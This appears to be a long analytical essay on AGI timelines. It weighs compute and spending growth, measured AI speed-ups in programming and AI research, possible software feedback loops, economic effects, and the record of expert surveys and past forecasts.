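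The formula gives a rough idea of how much AI would improve on a fixed training budget. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they alone should add about 7 points a year, half of the observed 14. But frontier training computation has grown about fivefold a year, which should add 10.5 points and leave only 3.5 for algorithms. The two calculations give different results, so at least one of the inputs is wrong. The slope of 6.5 may be too high, because larger models also tend to be newer and have better algorithms. Progress without growing computation might therefore be a quarter to half as fast as it has been recently.

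### Fuel for progress or a rate that can't last

Spending has grown faster than almost anyone expected. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year and thinks the trend can continue through 2030. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

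People with short timelines see this spending as a driver of progress toward AGI. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", and companies have already committed to building much of the next few years' capacity. If effective compute continues to grow about tenfold a year, it will rise by about four orders of magnitude by the end of 2030. AGI would then arrive by that date if it requires less than four orders of magnitude more effective compute than is available now.

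People with long timelines see the same growth as a sign of how much progress costs. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling, it would exceed US GDP, roughly $30 trillion a year, in less than five years. That can't happen without the kind of economic transformation being forecast. Basil Halperin, an economist who worked with Cunningham, describes this limit as running out of GDP.

Physical limits may apply earlier. A one-gigawatt data center, which uses roughly as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The computing power used in frontier training runs has been growing faster than the world's total AI computing capacity, which increases about 3.3-fold a year. This can't continue indefinitely, because each new run would take up a larger share of the world's chips.

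Local opposition has had less effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data center projects were cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and that projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. At Epoch's price, that sum would have paid for a little over two gigawatts.

Algorithmic progress depends on spending too. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort, which combines staff and experimental computing, and algorithmic efficiency have each grown about threefold a year. If that relationship holds, a company's algorithms would improve more and more slowly once its research budget stopped growing, even if better algorithms worked equally well in small training runs. AI that does research could replace some of the missing staff, but it would also need computing power.

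The two readings agree on almost everything until about 2030. They differ over whether companies can reach what AGI requires before growth slows, and spending figures are not evidence either way. Large investments show that investors expect valuable AI, but investors can be wrong, and a product can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars without being AGI.

### A gap of six orders of magnitude

To see how much a slowdown matters, suppose AGI needs a million times more effective compute than companies have today, a gap of six orders of magnitude. If computation grows 3.6-fold and algorithms improve threefold a year, the gap closes in:

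6 ÷ (log₁₀ 3.6 + log₁₀ 3) = 6 ÷ (0.56 + 0.48) ≈ 6 years

Now suppose spending stops growing. Epoch's figures imply that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training computation each year, since computation grows fivefold while costs grow 3.5-fold. Better and cheaper chips would therefore still increase computation by about 1.4-fold a year. If half the algorithmic gain, counted in orders of magnitude, disappears along with the faster growth, the gap takes:

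6 ÷ (log₁₀ 1.4 + ½ × log₁₀ 3) = 6 ÷ (0.15 + 0.24) ≈ 16 years

The assumption that half the gain disappears is only a guess between two extremes.

| Growth in computation | Algorithmic gain | Years to AGI | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6 | late 2032 |
| 1.4-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10 | 2036 |
| 1.4-fold a year | half of that (1.7-fold a year) | 16 | 2042 |
| 1.4-fold a year | none | 41 | 2068 |

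The last three rows have the same spending and chips. Their dates are more than 30 years apart only because the rows differ in what happens to algorithmic progress when growth in computation slows. Gundlach and colleagues raised that question, and nobody has answered it.

The slowdown in these examples begins immediately, but Epoch expects the trends to last through 2030. A forecaster who doesn't know the requirement might assign equal probability to gaps of every size from zero to twelve orders of magnitude. If growth stays fast until the end of 2030, she should give AGI a 34% chance of arriving by then, or almost 9% a year. If growth then falls to the rate in the table's third row, each later year gets about 3%. Compared with continued fast growth, this slowdown moves her median from 2032 to 2035 and raises the chance that AGI arrives after 2040 from zero to 34%.

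She puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 34% whether or not the slowdown comes. So she can agree that spending can't keep growing at this rate and still think AGI is more likely to arrive in each of the next four years than in any later year.

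## Measured effects on AI research, work and the economy

Forecasters can also look at how AI affects the people who already use it. The best-controlled evidence comes from studies that time programmers on individual tasks. Speed-ups inside AI companies are more directly relevant to AGI timelines but harder to measure, and effects on the whole economy are even harder to attribute to AI.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

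*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

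The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

Earlier field experiments had found productivity gains of 14–51%, but they measured output with counts such as lines of code. AI can inflate those counts by writing wordier code or splitting one change into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

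People with long timelines can cite the trial as evidence that AI helped much less with real work than its benchmark scores suggested. People with short timelines can reply that these developers knew their projects unusually well, that the projects had very high standards, and that only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not help. The slowdown is good evidence about the AI of early 2025 but weak evidence about current AI. The developers also misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, and this error may stay relevant for longer because many later estimates rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

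METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them withheld some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

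The withheld tasks were probably the ones on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger. But developers in the first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so withholding tasks may show only that developers expected AI to help. Still, the original group was 19% slower with AI and the ten developers who returned were 18% faster, which suggests that AI had improved, though ten people are too few to show by how much.

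METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers about their own productivity. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that were hardly worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small dataset. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

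### What AI companies measure

Forecasters care most about speed-ups at AI companies, since faster AI research could bring AGI closer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI wrote much of the code. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

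Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much faster research would be if the extra code were as good as the old. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else:

research speed-up = (growth in code)^0.5 = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This formula, called Cobb–Douglas, is common in economics and assumes that more of one input partly makes up for a shortage of another. Kwa found that the answer hardly changes under other assumptions. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets easier. For the total to grow eightfold, AI must then have made coding more than 20 times faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time on it, and AI only has to have made coding about four times faster. In both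 cases, research speeds up between 2.7- and 3.1-fold.

The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.83 times as much code per task (the central estimate) when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, its useful code output grew only 4.4-fold and research sped up about twofold. Kwa's best guess is a 2.5-fold speedup, though he says others at METR disagree with his model.

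OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher used over $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure what goes into research, so they could rise even if progress didn't speed up. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more computing power by then.

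Other figures from OpenAI show how much its researchers still do themselves. High-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output. Humans stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic tried to measure the share of its research that AI carries out in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how the company performed them, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated each category. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction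 while a person supervised. It did none of the work entirely by itself.

Claude was grading Claude, which is an obvious weakness. A more serious one for forecasting is that the share of work AI leads is not the same as the speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The remaining tasks would become the bottleneck, so automating half of all research might bring much less than half of the possible benefit.

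### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In its November assessment, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

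Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors. Only the first explanation would mean that the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate. AI then multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. With the lower estimate, a pace 1.4 times the old rate, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

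Anthropic's index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not extend to the open-ended work that AI still does badly. The report's readers also reacted differently because their expectations differed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says he moved his forecast only slightly because he had already expected a similar result. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so he had more reason to change his mind.

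### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Cotra estimates that if AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, the company's researchers must have sped up perhaps tenfold. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs, whose growth AI researchers don't speed up, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms also takes computation for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

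A tenfold speed-up, as Cotra defines it, is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is far more useful than having ten times as many colleagues. She calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar one, about twelvefold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same definition in the spring and judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely at that point.

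Kwa gets a smaller figure with a formula from Greenblatt, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and computation to the power of 0.45. Labour would then need to be 3.5 times as fast to double the pace. The formula leaves out the contribution of training compute and the exhaustion of easy ideas, both of which Cotra includes.

A tenfold speed-up in labour can support either a short or a long timeline. It suggests AI is already doing most of what researchers used to do, so full automation may be close. But it also means researchers working ten times as fast have only doubled the rate of progress. If Cotra is right about how the inputs combine, a further tenfold speed-up would make algorithms improve only about three times as fast, even before the ideas get harder.

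### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the feedback loop

Kokotajlo and Erdil both know about these speed-ups, but Kokotajlo puts the chance that the software feedback loop will take off before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil puts it at around 20%. In their November discussion with Patel, "take off" meant an intelligence explosion, in which the loop produces AI more competent than any human expert.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and weaknesses such as poor data efficiency to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil doubts that AI progress would keep speeding itself up in this way. An intelligence explosion would require AI to improve its own software by many orders of magnitude without much new real-world data, and to fit something like ten years of progress into six months.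 He doesn't think there is enough evidence for that.

A simplified model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose AI does all the research at a company whose chips are fixed. Each time its software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as much AI labour on the same chips. Doubling the labour multiplies the speed of research by 2^a, where *a* is between 0 and 1 and is lower if research is short of computation for experiments. Meanwhile, the next doubling in efficiency takes *d* times as much research as the last, because ideas get harder to find. So:

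time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = d ÷ 2^a

The table gives this ratio for some illustrative values.

| Research needed for the next doubling | Experiments matter as much as labour (a = 0.5) | Labour matters much more (a = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the last | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 1.6 times the last | 1.13 | 0.92 |

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if the ratio is below 1, and more time if it is above 1. If the first doubling took four months, software would become a thousand times as efficient in about 21 months with a ratio of 0.85. With a ratio of 1.13, it would take more than six years, about as long as it would if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as they have in the past. Progress at a fully automated research company could therefore accelerate rapidly or continue at roughly the old pace, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured well.

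The speed-up at Anthropic is weak evidence about the ratio, because the company's computing supply was growing quickly at the same time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that the redacted evidence includes the bottleneck analysis, which is the part most relevant to this dispute.

OpenAI has published a small piece of evidence from August, when it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. The computing power those models used for one type of training experiment fell by 59% in the following week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's researchers evidently had more experiments to run than chips to run them on, as Erdil's view would predict. However, this doesn't show how useful the extra experiments were, and AI with better judgment might learn as much from fewer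 experiments.

Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that their probabilities are not hugely different. Erdil gives an explosion a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, so he would move to 50% if he saw evidence four times as likely with an explosion coming as without one. Further acceleration while a company's computing power stayed flat might be strong enough evidence. Kokotajlo would have reason to move toward Erdil if algorithms improved no faster after AI had taken over nearly all the research.

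### Revenue, output and jobs

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This acceleration did not require either of the two main companies to grow faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

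OpenAI's growth may have slowed since. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2026 that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. That revenue is less than 0.2% of US GDP, so it could quadruple and still be hard to see in national statistics.

Todd argues that customers probably get more value from AI than they pay for, because competition from open models keeps prices down. People with short timelines can therefore treat revenue as a low estimate of how useful AI is. But a product can be very useful for programming and customer service without being close to AGI, and revenue alone doesn't measure how many other kinds of work AI could do.

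Effects on jobs are harder to detect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reviews the early evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it. Another study found that the overall mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable.

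Estimates of future productivity gains vary just as much. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to the growth of output per worker in countries highly exposed to it. The difference between the two measures is too small to explain the gap between the estimates.

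### Slow adoption or weaker systems

People who think AI is already very capable attribute its small economic effects to slow adoption. Companies have to reorganise work, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and even the most powerful technologies have sometimes taken decades to change national output. Others think AI has little effect because it can't yet do most jobs. For example, Epoch AI knows AI well and uses it heavily, but found that no leading model met its standard for an employee.

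AI companies can help show whether slow adoption or limited capability explains AI's modest effects elsewhere, because slow adoption is hardly a problem there. By August, AI was at least working together with people on more than 90% of Anthropic's research. If slow adoption alone were limiting AI's effects elsewhere, we would expect large effects inside the company, and METR did find a doubling. This supports the slow-adoption explanation for programming and other well-defined technical work. It is much weaker evidence about hospitals or law firms, where AI may be both less capable and slower to spread.

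In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept parts of both explanations. They call AI transformative and expect it to continue improving quickly, but they keep Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier view that adoption will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. On their view, we should expect weak economic effects in 2026 even if AI is improving rapidly, so those effects give little reason to lengthen a timeline for AI's capabilities and more reason to expect a long delay between a capability and its consequences.

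Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about AI's economic future is over this delay and the size of the effects that follow it. They surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and forecast the economy in each case. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches their current cost and reliability, which is at least close to AGI.

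Asking for both kinds of forecast can show why two people disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, that three economists all expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress. The first gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 4% growth if it happens, so she forecasts 2.4% overall. The second also expects 4% but puts the chance at 40%, and forecasts 2.8%. The third keeps the 20% chance but expects 10% growth, and forecasts 3.6%. In this example, disagreement about the economic effect of rapid progress changes the overall forecast more than disagreement about its probability.

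Karger and colleagues also found that most of the variation in experts' long-run economic forecasts came from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from beliefs about the pace of progress. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. The economists surveyed gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance on average, yet most forecast growth close to historical trends. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050. Their forecasts could be wrong, and they made them before most of the AI advances of 2026.

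If the economists are right, economic statistics are a poor guide to AGI timelines, since growth would remain fairly ordinary even after AI surpassed people at most tasks. A forecaster might think the small effects seen so far had an 80% chance of occurring if AGI will arrive by 2030, and a 95% chance if it will arrive after 2040. If she started with even odds between the two, she should lower her probability of the earlier date only to 46%. Someone who expects AGI to take only months to transform the economy should react just as little for now, because on that view the effects would not appear until AGI was almost here.

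## Expert surveys, past forecasts and attempts to reach agreement

Few people can weigh benchmarks, proofs and spending figures for themselves, so many rely on what experts expect. But people also read expert forecasts in opposite ways. Some take a median forecast of 2050 to mean that well-informed people see no sign of AGI arriving soon. Others take it as another case of experts underestimating AI.

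### The expert panel's dates

The median of 2050 comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most surveys recruit new people each time, so a change in the median may only reflect a change in who replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that surveying the same people again may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

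The panel answered the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote to its report gives a different definition, beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which would be harder to meet.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

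People who quote the 2050 date usually leave out the other 20%. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2039 from 25% to 20% (0.8 × 25%). It also moves the year by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived from 2050 to about 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

The panel's short-term forecast was nearly reached before the survey closed. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

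That forecast is also hard to reconcile with the panel's longer-term one. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. But the median expert expected that in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they answered the two questions without comparing them.

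### The same facts in fast and slow forecasts

Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations and found several facts on both sides.

| Fact | In fast forecasts | In slow forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress since ChatGPT's release in 2022 | It was immense, so five more years could bring highly autonomous systems | It was too modest to justify expecting rapid progress in the next five years |
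| Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve | Scores are about to reach the steep part | The fastest progress is over |
| AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Mathematical reasoning is improving quickly | Olympiad problems take an afternoon and need only known techniques |
| Waymo runs driverless taxis | The service more than doubles each year | Success in Phoenix won't carry over easily to Boston |

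The disagreement about the S-curve concerned FrontierMath, on which the best score at the time was 19%. If scores can rise to nearly 100%, then 19% is well below the middle of the curve and faster gains should follow. Expecting slow progress requires assuming a much lower ceiling, and many of the experts who gave low forecasts thought that language models had fundamental limits. The best score reached 94% by September 2026, so any fundamental limits the models have did not prevent a high score on this test.

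The Olympiad results were part of a dispute about whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, the median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those with high forecasts relied on a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. A sceptic cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the survey.

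Murphy and colleagues found few statistically significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Of 408 comparisons, only 32 (7.8%) were significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. These results do not support the popular idea that economists doubt AI and people in the industry believe in it, though the groups were small enough to hide modest differences.

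Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. If every expert adopted the median view, about half of the variation would remain.

### How wording moves the date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose forecasts depended heavily on the question. In aggregate, they gave a 50% chance that AI could do every *task* by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116.

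In the survey, different groups answered the two questions, and only the second group had to think about particular jobs first. They estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Grace and colleagues mention this possibility but don't know what caused the gap.

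The survey also asked for answers in two forms. Half the researchers gave the years by which they thought a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The others gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the question about tasks, the first form produced a 50% chance within 17 years, while the second produced a 50% chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 gives the two forms equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

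Even that date has to be constructed from the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the surveyed researchers give only a few pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst has to fit a full curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Someone who based an AGI forecast on forecasts for particular abilities would not normally move it by 13 years when those moved by one. More likely, ChatGPT changed the researchers' general impression of AI, and they based the date for all tasks on that impression.

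The LEAP survey has a complication of its own. It asks when more than half of the panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, because the institute wants questions that it can score. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how this can distort the result, using an earlier question about whether progress by 2030 would be "rapid". Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to announce it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel will announce rapid progress is then:

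0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

The actual question was even further from what readers wanted to know, because it asked what *share* of panelists would choose "rapid". The institute first reported the average answer of 23% as a probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after the criticism. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) raised a different objection to the same question. Even the slowest of the three scenarios included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030. Panelists who expected less progress had no scenario to choose, and calling that much progress "slow" may have made faster progress seem more normal.

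For the AGI question, the indirect wording could make the date earlier or later. A panelist who expects her colleagues to deny AGI's arrival for five years should give a date five years later than her own. One who expects them to mistake an impressive product for AGI should give an earlier date.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. 80,000 Hours compares two groups of superforecasters who used Metaculus's definition of AGI. In 2022, a group of 33 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, the group Samotsvety, which had studied AI more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains some of the difference, but people who choose to study AI closely may also have been more likely to expect a lot from it.

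The mid-century median predates these surveys. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of experts when AI would be able to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, and found even odds by about 2040 to 2050 (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*). Someone with a long timeline might conclude that informed opinion has stayed steady through a decade of hype. But the LEAP definition is much harder to meet, since it compares AI with 90th-percentile professionals instead of a typical person, so experts who give the same year now expect more capable AI by mid-century.

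Forecasters who build explicit models avoid some of these problems, but their dates depend on how they build the model. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project improved its model, and its median date for full coding automation became three to five years later than before. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the improvements changed the team's views more than the new evidence had.

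By April, the dates had moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The 80% time horizon was doubling faster than he had thought. He also lowered the horizon he thought the milestone required, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Another forecaster could have been just as impressed but made the "missing update" and raised the requirement instead.

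### Forecasts that came true early

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted well.

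| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| Todd, score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters, annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
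| AI researchers, AI solves a major open mathematical problem | about 2054 | 2026 |

The last forecast, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, was wrong by 28 years about an event less than two years away. A year earlier, the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed had put such a result 27 years away. Todd also did badly, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted it. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

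Todd blames his errors mostly on caution. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. That was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, though it meant his forecasts would look wrong whichever trend continued.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, but his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

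His comparison is also weaker evidence than the number of misses suggests. It covers one unusually fast period, in which even a forecaster with a good long-run record would probably have underestimated progress. The same acceleration raised scores in mathematics, programming and METR's tasks, so the five misses are closer to one large surprise than to five independent ones.

### Forecasts that failed

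People with long timelines can point to much older forecasts that failed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Moravec first forecast AGI for 2010.

Several recent predictions have also failed. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent public forecasts about AI, had settled five of its eleven predictions by September. It counted one success, a gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures were predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

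Some LEAP panelists gave failures like these as reasons for their slow forecasts. One called the prediction that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made about code "a fantastic dud".

One success in five is a poor score, but the site records what it calls the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. It also scores a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true, although a one-year delay hardly matters to someone choosing between 2030 and 2050. By Todd's standard, company leaders who are usually less than a year late are good forecasters.

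The older failed predictions tell us more about the people who made them than about AGI. Some experts have expected AGI within about twenty years in most decades since the 1950s, when it was certainly not close. If experts would make such predictions whether or not AGI was near, another one should not shorten anyone's timeline. But the earlier failures should not lengthen it much either, since Simon had nothing like today's systems to extrapolate from.

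The two records also cover different things. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would progress on tests and proofs and how quickly revenue would grow, while three of the four failed predictions on the website were about AI doing people's jobs. Both records are consistent with the view that AI will keep beating forecasts on tests and keep taking on jobs later than predicted. Revenue fits that view less well, because it measures what customers will pay for and has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected.

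### Whether slow benchmark forecasts mean late AGI dates

The LEAP experts were badly wrong about FrontierMath, so the 2050 forecast may be wrong in the same direction. The strength of this inference depends on where the 2050 forecast came from.

In the summer of 2025, when the best score was 19%, the median expert forecast was 75% by the end of 2030. That implied that the odds of solving a problem would double about every 18 months. Between that summer and September 2026, the odds doubled in a little under two and a half months on average, about eight times as fast as forecast, although corrected answer keys account for part of the difference.

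Now suppose, as an illustration, that an expert thinks AGI is 24 years away.

- If she reached that figure by extrapolating the kind of progress that benchmarks measure, and the faster rate lasts, then 24 years becomes 3 and her date moves to 2029.
- If half of the 24 years was for that kind of progress and the other half for something unrelated, such as learning on the job, she is left with 1.5 + 12 years, and her date moves to about 2040.
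- If she never thought benchmarks had much to do with it, her date stays at 2050.

The third expert is not being stubborn if she held this view before the scores came in. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a real example. An important difference between Eli Lifland, who expects AGI early, and Ege Erdil, who expects it late, is how much each trusts benchmarks to measure progress toward it.

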